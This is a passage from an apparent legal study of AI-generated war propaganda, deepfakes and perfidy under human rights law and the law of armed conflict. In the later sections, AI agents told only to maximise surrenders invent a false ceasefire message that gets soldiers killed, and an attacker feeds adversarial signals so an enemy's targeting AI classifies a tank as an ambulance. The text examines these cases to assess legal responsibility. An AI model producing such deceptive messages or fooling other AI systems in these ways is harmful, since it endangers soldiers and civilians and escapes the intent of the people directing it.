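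Like the British reservation, the American one covers both paragraphs of Article 20. Under its text, as given in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*), the article "does not authorize or require legislation or other action" that would restrict speech protected by US law. The United States therefore does not have to punish its citizens for advocating war. The reservation less clearly excuses a covert campaign by an American agency, since stopping the agency would not restrict anyone's protected speech.

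Russia has no reservation to Article 20, so it is fully bound. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so Article 20 does not bind it as a treaty. Governments that did not accept the ban on war propaganda, including several of the European states most worried about Russian propaganda, are in a weak position to accuse others of breaking it.

States that made no reservation to the ban on war propaganda have often done little to implement it. In 1983 the Committee complained that some had no law against such propaganda and no plan to pass one. Aswad examined what states told the Committee between 2011 and 2022, when it reviewed more than 130 reports. She gives 13 examples of states that reported criminal penalties, including Russia, Ukraine, Pakistan and South Africa. Colombia's offence covers only attempts to provoke a war against Colombia. Belize had no law and no plans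 for one. Many other governments cited laws expressing their countries' commitment to peace.

The Committee has seldom pressed states on the war paragraph. In 2013 it told Finland that Finland's reservation was "without basis", but when it reviewed Russia in late 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it did not mention Russian war propaganda. By 2023 it had not decided any individual complaint centred on the paragraph. Lawyers therefore have almost no decided cases to work from, and their disagreements about its meaning are still largely theoretical.

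### What counts as propaganda for war

The Committee's 1983 comment applies the prohibition to any propaganda "threatening or resulting in" aggression or a breach of the peace that violates the UN Charter. The prohibition does not cover advocacy of self-defence, or of self-determination in accordance with the Charter.

This makes "war" the easier of the two terms. Most scholars take it to mean a war of aggression between states, which leaves out civil wars. Some cases are still hard to judge because nearly every government that attacks another claims to be defending someone. The Security Council and the courts may take years to rule on such a claim, or may never rule on it.

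"Propaganda" is harder to define. In ordinary English it covers any deliberate effort to spread ideas for a cause, including true ones. Aswad limits it to intentionally spreading information that is likely to lead to imminent war. She bases this definition on Article 19 of the covenant, which protects freedom of expression and requires any restriction to be set out clearly in law, serve a legitimate aim such as national security, and be necessary for that aim.

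In *General Comment 34* (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that a restriction justified under Article 20 must also meet these conditions. Aswad applies them to a law that simply bans "propaganda for war" and finds it too vague, because people could not tell which opinions it made illegal. Aswad also finds that it would go further than necessary, because it would punish someone for praising a war that nobody was about to start, when a government could answer that person without a ban.

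The convention on racial discrimination bans the "dissemination" of ideas of racial superiority, and its text does not mention the likelihood of harm. The committee that monitors the convention still considers the speaker's intention and how likely and imminent the harm is, and Aswad thinks the war paragraph needs the same treatment.

Opponents of this narrow reading can point to the drafting history. Proposals to limit the war paragraph to incitement failed. The drafters used "incitement" in the hatred paragraph, so its absence from the war paragraph looks deliberate. Kearney concluded that the ban may extend beyond incitement. According to the Centre for Law and Democracy (2022), most states wanted a broader meaning, and the minority accepted the final wording on the understanding that it would mean something close to incitement. The 21 votes against the text suggest that some of the minority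 were not reassured.

Manfred Nowak, who wrote a standard commentary on the covenant, takes a middle position. His test is whether the propaganda aims to create or reinforce a willingness to wage a war of aggression. He has in mind propaganda as intense as Nazi Germany's, and mostly false or exaggerated, but he does not require war to be imminent. Zaghdoudi likewise reads the Committee's 1983 definition as being about the content's objective, but Aswad reads the definition's phrase "threatening or resulting in" as requiring a real risk of war.

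Aswad's argument from vagueness is convincing, since a government that can jail people for "propaganda" can jail almost any critic. Her imminence requirement is easier to dispute, because governments can spend years persuading a population that a neighbouring country is not a real country, and the persuading is finished by the time an invasion is imminent. Zaghdoudi makes the related point that countering such propaganda becomes much harder once fighting has begun.

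The case for a narrow reading also rests on protecting speakers, but a foreign intelligence service has no right to free expression under the covenant. It would make sense to define the speech that states must punish narrowly, and the propaganda that they must not produce themselves more broadly. The text does not draw this distinction, however, so one definition has to cover both.

### RT France v. Council and propaganda during a war

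The best-known ruling on the treaty's ban on war propaganda came from the European Union's General Court. In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the EU suspended the broadcasts of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in its member states. RT's French company sued, arguing that the suspension violated its freedom of expression, and lost on 27 July 2022.

The judges decided the case mainly under the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights. They found that the ban had a legal basis, served public order and security, and was proportionate. They also held that the ban left the core of free expression intact, because it was temporary and RT's journalists could still do interviews in the EU.

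The judges turned to the covenant only after that, and only briefly. They reasoned that because Article 20 refers to "any" propaganda for war, it covers more than incitement to a future war. In their view, it also covers repeated and concerted statements that support an ongoing unlawful war, especially when the statements come from an outlet that the aggressor state controls.

Aswad criticises the ruling because the judges discussed Article 20 without Article 19, although the Human Rights Committee applies Article 19's conditions to every ban under Article 20. Other scholars object that the Council, a political body, imposed the ban instead of an independent regulator, and that the judges deferred too readily to the Council.

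The ruling is of limited use as a guide to influence operations. The judges were deciding whether the EU could suspend a broadcaster, not whether Russia had broken the covenant. RT also broadcast under its own name. The reasoning about concerted statements from a state-controlled outlet would fit a network of secret accounts at least as well, but no party asked the court about one.

Experts disagree about whether the war paragraph applies after a war has started. Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, wrote in 2022 that it covers incitement to war but not propaganda during war, because an attacked state must be able to rally support for its defence. Aswad agrees, mainly because she thinks ambiguities in a speech ban should be resolved in favour of speech. Zaghdoudi and the media scholar Andrei Richter think the prohibition continues during the fighting.

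Khan's reason does not require her conclusion, because the Committee had already exempted advocacy of self-defence. A victim state can therefore call its citizens to arms at any time without breaching Article 20. The time limit mostly benefits the aggressor, whose propaganda would become lawful under the war paragraph on the day its troops crossed the border. The free-expression argument for the limit is stronger, because a wartime ban would also affect private citizens who support their own government's war.

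### The threshold for incitement to hatred

The hatred paragraph has received much more attention. In 2012, experts from a series of UN workshops met in Rabat, Morocco, and adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, which does not bind states. They proposed a high threshold for treating speech as criminal incitement, with six factors for a court to weigh. The table applies these factors to an automated operation such as State A's.

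| Factor | What a court would ask | Effect of using AI personas |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Were tensions high enough to make the words dangerous? | None directly, though agents can wait for a tense moment |
| Speaker | What standing did the speaker have with the audience? | An invented citizen has little; an invented cleric or officer has more |
| Intent | Did the speaker mean to incite? Recklessness is not enough | The officers' instructions are the best evidence |
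| Content and form | How direct and provocative was the speech? | Agents can produce many versions, some milder than others |
| Extent | How public, widespread and frequent was it? | Thousands of accounts weigh heavily if real people read them |
| Likelihood | Was there a reasonable probability of harm, and how soon? | Low engagement makes harm less likely |

Automation matters most for extent, meaning how often a message appeared and how many people it reached. A court assessing extent can take account of a whole network of accounts, whereas it is not obvious how frequency would count in a test of coercion.

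Frank La Rue, then the special rapporteur, recommended a similar list to governments in the same year, with severity as a separate element. The paragraph on war propaganda has no such guidance. Khan has asked the UN human rights office to write some, and Access Now and the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 support the idea.

### When a machine writes the text

Neither paragraph of Article 20 requires a human author. Both apply to kinds of expression, so it makes no difference whether an officer or a language model drafted a call to invade a neighbour. A court would still need to find intention, and it would look for that in the people who set the system's goals. If State A's officers told the agents to build support for an invasion, it would not matter that the officers never saw the individual posts. If an agent began advocating war without instructions, intention would be much harder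 to establish, which is a problem for the law on responsibility.

Bots and states have no speech rights under the covenant, because its civil and political rights belong to individuals. State A therefore cannot claim a human right to address State B's voters. But people who use bots to spread their own opinions keep their freedom of expression, and Article 19 also protects readers' freedom to receive information "regardless of frontiers". A government would struggle to show that a law against all automated political posts was necessary, since it would affect an exile who uses software to translate and publish essays. It could more easily justify a law aimed at foreign agencies that covertly call for an invasion.

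Article 19 also protects freedom of opinion, which governments may not restrict at all. Khan wrote that non-consensual manipulation of someone's thinking, such as indoctrination, violates this freedom, and Zaghdoudi suggests that microtargeted war advertisements could too. Such a violation would be hard to prove on present evidence, because personalisation adds little to AI's persuasive effect.

AI does add a new way to fabricate evidence. *Old Propaganda, New Technology* (Nguyen, 2026) lists fake footage of an enemy atrocity among the possible uses of deepfakes in conflict, because it can justify retaliation. If a government made such a video to win support for an attack, it would be among the clearest examples of what the drafters feared, even if it contained no call for war. The Lieber Institute's *Propaganda in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the lawyer Sally Longworth, gives Russia's false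 claims of genocide in Ukraine before the 2022 invasion as an example of propaganda for war. Convincing video would have made those claims easier to believe.

### Campaigns in which no single message calls for war

A cautious operator can avoid calling for war. One persona might share a story about an invented massacre, another might write that the border was always artificial, and a third might praise the discipline of State A's army. On Aswad's reading, a court that considered each post separately would probably find nothing to prohibit, because none is likely to lead to imminent war. Nowak's definition fits such a campaign better because he looks for an aim that the posts share. The General Court's phrase "continuous, repeated, and concerted statements" also lets a judge consider the posts together.

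Zaghdoudi found no specific rule on propaganda for war in the policies of Google, Meta, TikTok or X. Moderators mostly judge one item at a time, and a single advertisement seldom reveals the campaign behind it. Zaghdoudi proposes extending the companies' rules on coordinated fake accounts, because those rules already address behaviour across many accounts.

Meta has the closest thing to a relevant rule. It bars governments that have imposed long-lasting blocks on social media from using their official accounts to deny the use of force during an unlawful attack on another state's territory. The rule does not apply to other governments.

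Zaghdoudi concentrates on paid advertising, which lets a government reach a chosen audience without attracting followers. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Israel's foreign ministry ran a large campaign aimed at European countries on X, YouTube and other platforms. One video showed cartoon unicorns set to a lullaby. Its text, addressed to parents, asserted that Hamas had murdered 40 infants and asked viewers to "stand with us". Zaghdoudi argues that this advertisement did not clearly break any platform's rules on incitement or disinformation, but could, together with others, form part of propaganda for war.

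Whether the video is propaganda for war also depends on the meaning of "war". Israel describes its campaign in Gaza as self-defence, and the Committee exempted advocacy of self-defence. Anyone who calls the video propaganda for war must therefore first show that the campaign was a war of aggression. Platform moderators are poorly placed to make that judgement, which makes the companies' reluctance to adopt a rule easier to understand.

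Paid distribution helps investigators because the buyer leaves a payment record and a list of the audiences it selected. If the platform keeps these records, they are useful evidence of intent and extent. Google removed about 30 violent advertisements related to Gaza from its public library, so researchers could no longer examine them there. Zaghdoudi recommends a secure archive that courts could use.

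### The call to support an invasion

Article 20 best fits the third stage of the invented operation, in which State A's personas urge the people of State B to support an invasion of their country. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists invasion. State A would probably present the invasion as the rescue of a threatened minority, as Russia did, and its lawyers might rely on the exception for self-determination. That exception covers only advocacy that accords with the Charter, which does not allow one state to invade another for this purpose.

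Article 20 applies even though the audience is foreign, because the Committee wrote that it covers propaganda whether its aims are "internal or external to the State concerned". The posts are harder to classify as war propaganda, which normally prepares people to fight, because they prepare people to give in. Read literally, Nowak's definition would exclude them, since they do not make the people of State B willing to wage war. Zaghdoudi's description covers them directly because it includes making people more accepting of unlawful force. The Committee's phrase about propaganda "threatening" aggression also covers them if they are meant to weaken resistance or to create an apparent invitation.

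Aswad's test gives a less certain answer. State A's leaders may already have decided to invade, in which case the posts accompany the war but are not likely to lead to it. Her test works well for a private agitator who might provoke a war that would otherwise not happen, but badly for a government that is both the propagandist and the attacker, because the government's own decision is the main cause of the war. State B could reply that the posts were meant to produce a welcome for the invaders, and that leaders who expect a welcome are more likely to attack. If the invasion was months away, the imminence requirement would still be a problem.

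State B's best claim is that State A broke its duty to refrain from such propaganda. It could also claim that State A failed to prohibit it, though State A may well have a suitable statute that it does not enforce against its own officers. State B does not need to show that State A owed human rights duties to readers abroad, because State A's officers work on its own territory, where its law must apply. ARTICLE 19's *Clearing the Fog of War* (2024) calls the question of duties to readers abroad underexplored.

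State B, too, must prohibit war propaganda that reaches its people, and could prosecute anyone within its jurisdiction who helped to spread the propaganda. If State A hired a private company in a third country, Article 20 would require that country to have a law covering the company's work, unless the country had made a reservation.

State B would have trouble finding somewhere to bring its claim. One state can complain about another to the Human Rights Committee under Article 41 of the covenant, but only if both have accepted the procedure. State B could still protest publicly and consider countermeasures, as for any other breach. If neither state had opted out of the war paragraph, State B could at least cite it as a treaty obligation.

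### Why the first two stages mostly escape

The divisive posts of the first stage do not advocate war between states, so the war paragraph does not apply. It would not apply even if the posts pushed State B towards civil war, because "war" is usually taken to mean aggression by one state against another. State B could argue that the posts weakened the population ahead of the later invasion, but it would need evidence that State A's officers already had the invasion in mind.

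The hatred paragraph could apply to some of the posts. It covers hatred on national, racial or religious grounds, so it does not reach contempt for a political party, however violent the language. The danger is greater when an operation sorts people by ethnicity or faith, as the Malaysian platform in Anthropic's report did. Posts in which personas urged one religious group to attack another's shops would plausibly meet the Rabat threshold, particularly during unrest, but posts that merely complained about immigration would not.

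In the second stage, the false voting date falls outside Article 20 because it advocates neither war nor hatred, however many people it keeps from voting. State B would have to rely on other rules, including the covenant's separate protection of the right to vote. The fabricated video also falls outside Article 20 if it only makes the candidate look corrupt. Article 20 might apply if the video showed the candidate insulting a religious minority and was timed to provoke attacks on or by that minority. But State A might still escape the ban, because the hatred paragraph applies to people who advocate hatred, and State A would argue that it meant to discredit a politician.

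## Lawful and unlawful deception in armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies from the fourth stage of the hypothetical operation, when State A invades State B. It allows armies to deceive each other in many ways, such as hiding troops, building dummy tanks and broadcasting false orders. They may not fake a surrender in order to kill the soldiers who accept it, and they must take care to spare civilians.

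### When this law applies

On the prevailing view, the rules on war between states apply as soon as one state uses armed force against another, even briefly and even if both governments deny fighting. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a worked example in its online guide to cyber law, a cyber operation alone could also start an armed conflict if its effects resembled those of conventional weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether a cyber operation that only causes disruption could do so. Posts by fake citizens are far from enough to start an armed conflict, so the first three stages, including the call to support an invasion, fall outside this body of law.

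After the invasion, the law covers anything State A does in connection with the war, whether it uses artillery or a text message. A state cannot avoid these rules by disguising the fighting, though it can make them harder to apply. In the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare*, Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, imagines a state that sends in special forces and circulates fake videos presenting them as local insurgents. The two states would still legally be at war, but the victim state might not realise it in time.

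Fewer treaty rules govern civil wars, but the ban on perfidy applies to them as customary law. Perfidy means deceiving an enemy into relying on legal protection in order to betray that trust. In a 1995 ruling quoted by the Case Matrix Network, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia pointed to a Nigerian judgment that rebels must not pose as civilians while fighting.

### The elements of perfidy

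Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. A violation requires an invitation to trust in legal protection, an intention to betray that trust, and a resulting death, injury or capture.

Perfidy invites a soldier to believe either that the enemy is legally bound to spare him or that he is legally bound to spare the enemy. Article 37 gives examples such as pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. A lie about anything else is not perfidy, even if it kills many people.

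*Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (Akkuş, 2025) gives an example in which a country's media report that most men have left a farming village to fight elsewhere. The enemy sends 500 soldiers to capture it, and uniformed defenders ambush them. Akkuş suggests that this is perfidy on a literal reading, but concludes that it is probably lawful. That conclusion is right, but the ambush is not perfidy even on a literal reading, because soldiers on their way to seize a village do not believe that the law protects them from its defenders.

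The deceiver must also intend the betrayal. A soldier who surrenders sincerely and later grabs a rifle has acted unlawfully, but his surrender was not a trick.

Perfidy requires a result, so failed attempts are not covered. If a fighter dresses as a farmer to get close to a patrol but is arrested before he can shoot, he has not committed perfidy, because nobody has died. Geoffrey Corn (not the Corn who wrote on strategic fraud in elections) argued in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) that this weakens deterrence and that states should recognise an offence of attempted perfidy. Sean Watts argued more broadly in *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014) that states have turned a principle of honourable fighting that soldiers understood into a narrow list of elements better suited to legal advisers. Most of the AI fakes that researchers have documented in recent wars fooled few soldiers, so a claim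 of perfidy would usually fail for lack of a result.

### Whether capture counts

Governments disagree about whether customary law prohibits using perfidy to capture an enemy. The 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare prohibited only killing or wounding treacherously. Article 37 added capture, but this addition binds only the Protocol's parties unless it has also become custom. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war* sets out the two positions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes capture in the prohibition in its study of customary law, while the US *Law of War Manual* advises that capturing enemies by such deception "may not be prohibited".

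This dispute matters for the wars of 2025 and 2026 because Israel, Iran and the United States have not ratified the Protocol. Russia and Ukraine have, so Article 37 applies in full to their war. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court does not settle the dispute, because the war crime it defines covers only treacherous killing or wounding.

A Colombian operation in 2008 gives some support to the American view. Soldiers posing as a humanitarian mission freed 15 hostages from the FARC, a guerrilla group, and captured two guerrillas without firing a shot. Hardly any government objected, but this is weak evidence of a rule that allows such captures, since few governments would complain about a bloodless rescue.

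### Ruses and the permission to misinform

Article 37 also permits ruses of war. These are acts meant to mislead an adversary or make him act recklessly, provided they break no other rule of armed conflict and do not invite him to trust in legal protection. The article's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The treaty therefore expressly permits some false information, which no rule on peacetime propaganda does.

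Ruses can be deadly. Nasu mentions reports that in May 2021 the Israeli army used false information about a ground advance into Gaza to lure Hamas fighters into their tunnels, where it could attack them. This was a ruse because the fighters went underground for military reasons and had no legal protection there.

### Four kinds of battlefield deepfake

Most lawyers treat a fake order attributed to an enemy commander as a ruse. In the Lieber Institute's *"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Eric Jensen and Summer Crockett give the example of a fake commander's message that redirects troops or supplies. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 lists "bogus orders" among permitted ruses, as Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars* notes.

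Akkuş disagrees, arguing that a deepfake of a commander meets the criteria for perfidy if it sends troops into a weak position where the enemy kills or captures them. But soldiers obey such an order because they think it is genuine, not because they think it gives them legal protection. His reading would prohibit most of the misinformation that the law permits, because the point of misleading an army is usually to defeat it.

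A better argument against the fake commander rests on his uniform. Article 39 of the Protocol forbids using an enemy's flags, insignia or uniforms during an attack, or to help or hinder military operations. CCDCOE describes a narrow reading that covers only physical objects and a broader one that includes symbols on a screen. On the broader reading, a realistic video of State B's general in uniform might break Article 39, although the same order by radio would not. Lawyers who defend bogus orders would probably answer that soldiers should expect the enemy to imitate their communications and should check them.

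A feigned surrender is the clearest case of perfidy. Jensen and Crockett imagine a fake video in which a country's chief of defence announces that the enemy has agreed to surrender and that his troops must stand down to receive it. The troops comply, and the approaching enemy attacks. This is perfidy, even though it resembles a bogus order from the troops' own commander, because the troops held their fire in the belief that they were legally obliged to accept a surrender.

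Misuse of a protected emblem can break the law even if nobody is hurt. The Völkerrechtsblog article describes a deepfake of an ICRC representative who invites a commander to peace talks so that the sender can attack the commander's delegation on the way. The attack would be perfidy. But the rules on the red cross, the white flag and similar signs are absolute, so a sender who used the emblem in the deepfake would breach them before any attack. It is less clear whether pretending to be the ICRC online without displaying its emblem breaks the same rules.

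A false ceasefire announcement is slightly harder to classify, because a ceasefire is not among Article 37's listed examples. But the list is not exhaustive, and a soldier who trusts a ceasefire thinks the enemy has a legal duty not to attack him. The US Army's 1956 field manual on land warfare called it treacherous to broadcast to the enemy that an armistice existed when it did not. If the sender used the pause only to move supplies, the deception would still fall outside Article 37, because nobody would have been killed, injured or captured through it.

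### The fake surrender of President Zelensky

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, a fabricated video of Volodymyr Zelensky circulated on social media. In it, he appeared to tell Ukrainians that his efforts had failed and advise the country's defenders to "lay down your weapons and return to your families", according to Entrepreneur's *A deepfake video of Volodymyr Zelenskyy circulates on social networks*. Hackers also broke into the television channel Ukraine 24 and changed its on-screen caption to announce the same surrender. Fortune (2022) reported that the video did not fool soldiers, whose government had warned them to expect such a trick. The channel quickly declared the message false, and Zelensky posted a denial.

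The fake Zelensky video was not perfidy, because nobody is known to have died or been captured as a result of it. Perfidy also requires deceiving the enemy about legal protection, and the false Zelensky told soldiers to stop fighting without saying that Russian troops were legally bound to leave them alone. The video was closer to a fake order from their own commander-in-chief. Investigators did not publicly establish who made it.

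The answer might have been different if many soldiers had obeyed and Russian troops had shot them on their way home. A Ukrainian lawyer could argue that the talk of returning to families implied that a ceasefire had ended the fighting. A Russian lawyer could reply that soldiers who drop their weapons and walk away have not surrendered to anyone, and that the speech made no promise on Russia's behalf. The Russian argument fits the wording of the speech better, but an added sentence announcing a truce would have reversed the result.

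### AI systems that deceive other AI systems

Some armies use AI to identify targets, so a deception can now work without any human believing it. White, Kwik and Velenczei give an example in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). An army's surveillance system detects a convoy that transmits humanitarian codes, moves like a medical evacuation and matches entries in a protected registry. The system recommends holding fire, and a second AI system accepts the recommendation. The convoy's vehicles, which are unmanned, then release armed drones and kill defenders.

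Article 37 refers to inviting an adversary's "confidence" and leading "him to believe" something, but an algorithm does not believe anything. CCDCOE reports that experts disagree about the example of a hacker who poses as a medical provider to an enemy commander's insulin pump and makes it deliver a fatal overdose. Some think gaining the trust of a computer system is enough for perfidy, while others require a human to have been deceived.

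White, Kwik and Velenczei propose to treat reliance "functionally", so that an army relies on a protective signal when its system holds fire because it has classified something as protected. Their main argument is that an army that builds its systems to respect medical vehicles makes them easier to trick, and if the trick were legal, armies would have a reason to make their systems ignore protective signals. They call this a compliance paradox. The original ban follows the same logic, since soldiers who cannot trust white flags will start to shoot at people who carry them.

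This argument is persuasive for the convoy. If its codes are among those the Protocol reserves for medical transport, the convoy breaks the law on any view, because misusing such signals is unlawful in itself. The disagreement matters more where an attacker transmits what looks like random noise to a human but makes the enemy's software classify a tank as an ambulance. Nobody has displayed a false sign, so the trick resembles jamming a radar. White, Kwik and Velenczei would still call it perfidy if the attacker deliberately engineered the mistake and exploited it. Their view fits the purpose of the rule better than its wording, and a criminal court might hesitate to adopt it, because the International Criminal Court's statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly.

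The proposal covers only deliberate conduct by the people who design or direct a system. A state might claim that its software had learned the deception without anyone intending it, and the other side would need access to the software to disprove this.

### Rules that protect civilians from information operations

Deceiving civilians is not perfidy, because perfidy requires winning the adversary's trust. In CCDCOE's example, a state hacks a Red Cross app and announces that aid is available beside a bridge, so that crowds block the enemy's reinforcements. Soldiers die as a result, but the state has not committed perfidy because the people it deceived were civilians. It has arguably still misused the Red Cross name.

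Many of the rules that protect civilians also apply only to "attacks", meaning operations reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. Most false messages fall below this threshold. According to the Tallinn commentary, even a tweet that caused panic by falsely reporting a deadly epidemic would be neither an attack nor a threat of one. Parties to a conflict may also try to turn the enemy's population against its government, as Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha, legal advisers at the ICRC, accept in *Foghorns of war* (2023). They add that the law of armed conflict has no rule protecting the truth as such. But three limits still apply to such operations.

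The ban on terror covers acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, so words can break it. It is harder to decide when a lie is a threat. The Völkerrechtsblog article concludes that current law would allow a deepfake of a president and a general discussing a nuclear strike on a third country, despite the panic it could cause. Jensen and Crockett think a fake warning of a nuclear attack could violate the ban, and Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha write the same of false air-raid alarms designed to terrorise people or drive them out. It helps to ask who, if anyone, appears to be about to attack. A false alarm sent by the state whose bombers people fear works as a threat from that state, while a rumour about a disease threatens no violence.

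The second limit is the duty under Article 57 of the Protocol to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. Nasu regards this as a duty of due diligence, which requires commanders to consider how a deepfake might affect civilians and take feasible steps to reduce the harm. In Jensen and Crockett's surrender scenario, the troops' celebrations draw townspeople out of their shelters just before the attack. The attackers may have breached this duty even though they aimed the video at soldiers.

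The third limit is the ban on encouraging violations. The leading authority is the same International Court judgment that produced the coercion test. In 1983 the CIA prepared a Spanish-language manual on psychological operations in guerrilla warfare and supplied it to the contras. The manual recommended "neutralising" selected judges and officials for propaganda effect, and suggested how to justify shooting civilians who tried to leave a town. The Court found, by fourteen votes to one, that the United States had encouraged acts contrary to the general principles of humanitarian law by producing and distributing the manual. It did not hold the United States responsible for any such acts the contras had committed.

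The Court based this on the duty to respect the Geneva Conventions and ensure respect for them, which it held to include a duty not to encourage others to break them. It also considered whether violations were likely or foreseeable. According to the extracts in the ICRC's *ICJ, Nicaragua v. United States*, the relevant question was whether Washington knew, or must have known, of the allegations against the contras when the manual came out, and the Court did not have to decide whether the contras had committed the alleged violations. A text can therefore break this rule without anyone acting on it, whereas perfidy requires a victim.

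This makes the rule unusually useful against AI-generated incitement, most of which reaches few people. The coordinator of the Bangui operation, for example, wanted text that named real people as militants so that the security forces would target them. If a state published such a list during an armed conflict, knowing that the people named were civilians and that its allies killed suspects, its conduct would be close to what the Court condemned in 1986.

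### AI fakes in the wars with Iran

The best-documented case of an AI fake timed to a military strike comes from the bombing of Evin Prison in Tehran on 23 June 2025. Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the events minute by minute in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. Israeli aircraft struck the prison between 11:17 and 12:18. At 12:05, an X account in a network of more than 50 fake profiles posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison gate, which several news outlets republished as real. From 12:36, the network urged people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and told them the area was safe.

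Fittarelli and colleagues judged that the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one. They based this partly on how quickly the posts appeared, which suggested that the operators knew about the strikes in advance. This is strong circumstantial evidence, though it does not identify the agency.

Even if Israel ran the network, the video was probably lawful. The prison really was under attack, and the people deceived were civilians and journalists. Calling for an uprising is not prohibited either. The assurance that the area was safe is much harder to defend. The bombing had stopped 18 minutes earlier, but a prison with armed guards and damaged buildings, in a city still under attack, is a dangerous place to send a crowd. If the posts were part of the military operation, as their timing suggests, the duty of constant care would require the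 operators to consider that danger. One post drew 46,000 views and the others almost no genuine engagement, so the appeal may have persuaded hardly anyone. That would reduce the harm, but the duty concerns the care the operators took before posting.

During the same war, according to The Jerusalem Post, Israelis received texts that appeared to come from the army's Home Front Command, warning of terrorist attacks in bomb shelters and telling people to stay out of them. Officials suspected Iranian or pro-Iranian groups. The Jewish Chronicle quoted Israel's cyber directorate as calling the messages an attempt to sow panic, and noted that they contained no malicious links. There is no sign that AI was needed to write them. If a state sent such texts while firing missiles at the same cities, it would be hard to see any purpose except to terrify people or expose them to the missiles, and either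 purpose would be unlawful.

In March 2026, during a later war, some Israelis with Android phones received a link that appeared to offer live information about shelters as they ran from an Iranian missile strike. Klepper (2026) reported in *'There are a lot more attacks happening that aren't being reported'* that the link installed spyware and that researchers attributed the operation to Iran. Spying is generally lawful in war, but people might be reading a fake app when they need to find a real shelter, so constant care is again the most relevant rule.

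Most fakes of the 2026 war were ordinary propaganda, which the law of armed conflict does not prohibit. The New York Times counted more than 110 AI-generated images and videos in two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. One picture of sunken American warships drew over 100 million views. The Iranian state-linked newspaper Tehran Times posted an AI-made satellite image of a destroyed US radar, which the German broadcaster DW traced to a base that Iran had in fact hit. The official account of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video in which he appeared to urge Iranians, in Farsi, to take to the streets. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reported that the footage was real but the voice was AI-generated. He was speaking to Iranians under his own name, so the artificial voice makes little legal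 difference.

The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war from public curiosity, so publishing even genuine images of them can be unlawful. PolitiFact found AI-generated images of US soldiers supposedly captured by Iran. A picture of an invented prisoner exposes no real person, so it probably does not breach the Convention. A deepfake of a real captive confessing would humiliate him and should count as a breach.

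Fakes can also help an army to deny what it has done. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, describe how AI casts doubt on real evidence. They begin with the US strikes on 28 February 2026 that hit an elementary school in Minab, killing at least 168 people, many of them children. EBU fact-checkers found that X's chatbot Grok had wrongly labelled a genuine photograph of the damage as old, and that Iran's embassy in Austria had posted an AI-made picture of a bloodied schoolbag. The fake picture gave sceptics a reason to doubt the real attack. No rule of armed conflict directly forbids such a lie, but states must investigate suspected war crimes, and a government that forged evidence to obstruct an investigation would breach that duty.

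### Proposals to protect civilians better

Two works from 2025 address this weakness. In *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations*, Kaine Wofford, then a law student at Georgetown, proposes banning information operations that are directed at civilians and threaten their survival, if they are excessive in relation to the expected military benefit. The ban would apply below the threshold of an attack, so it would cover false information about shelters or medical supplies. His main example is Russian disinformation about evacuation times and routes in Ukraine, which he says increased casualties.

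This proposal's weakness is its balancing test. Under existing law, an army may weigh military advantage against civilian deaths only when it attacks a military target and harms civilians incidentally. Wofford would allow a similar calculation for messages aimed at civilians, and would count political gains, such as reducing the enemy's international support, as advantages. A government could argue that misleading families about where to find safety was worth it. A flat ban on knowingly giving civilians false safety information would protect them better and would still let armies tell other lies.

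Akkuş recommends reforms to the law of armed conflict to reduce the harm from deepfakes, but doubts that states will adopt them soon enough to affect how armies fight. That doubt is reasonable because neither side in a war wants to be the first to give up a cheap weapon. Jensen and Crockett had already suggested banning publicly circulated deepfakes in armed conflict and adopting practical measures such as watermarks. A later section considers whether a general treaty would do better.

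### The fake order to surrender

In stage four, State A sends State B's soldiers a fake order to surrender. Whether this is lawful depends on what else the message tells them and on what State A does when they obey.

| What the soldiers believe | What State A does next | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Their general has ordered them to surrender | Takes them prisoner and treats them properly | Lawful ruse |
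| Their general has ordered them to surrender | Shoots them as they give themselves up | Unlawful killing, and perfidy if planned |
| A ceasefire is in force | Attacks and kills some of them | Perfidy |
| The Red Cross will escort them home | Captures them | Misuse of the Red Cross name; perfidy if the ban on capture binds State A |
| Nobody who keeps fighting will be taken alive | Anything | Unlawful threat to give no quarter |

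The deception in the first row is not perfidy, even though it led to capture and Article 37 mentions capture. The soldiers trusted that the law would protect them once they surrendered, and State A honored that protection. They were deceived only about who had given the order. In the fourth row, by contrast, the soldiers came out only because they expected a neutral escort.

Automation can turn a lawful ruse into perfidy without anyone deciding to do so. State A's officers might tell their AI agents only to persuade as many soldiers as possible to surrender. The agents write thousands of messages, and one falsely announces a ceasefire, because frightened people are more willing to leave a trench if they think the shooting has stopped. An artillery unit that knows nothing about the message then kills the soldiers who come out. The message invited the soldiers' trust, but it is hard to find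 anyone who intended to betray them. The officers could prevent this by forbidding the agents to mention ceasefires, surrenders by State A's own forces, or the Red Cross.

### The fake evacuation route

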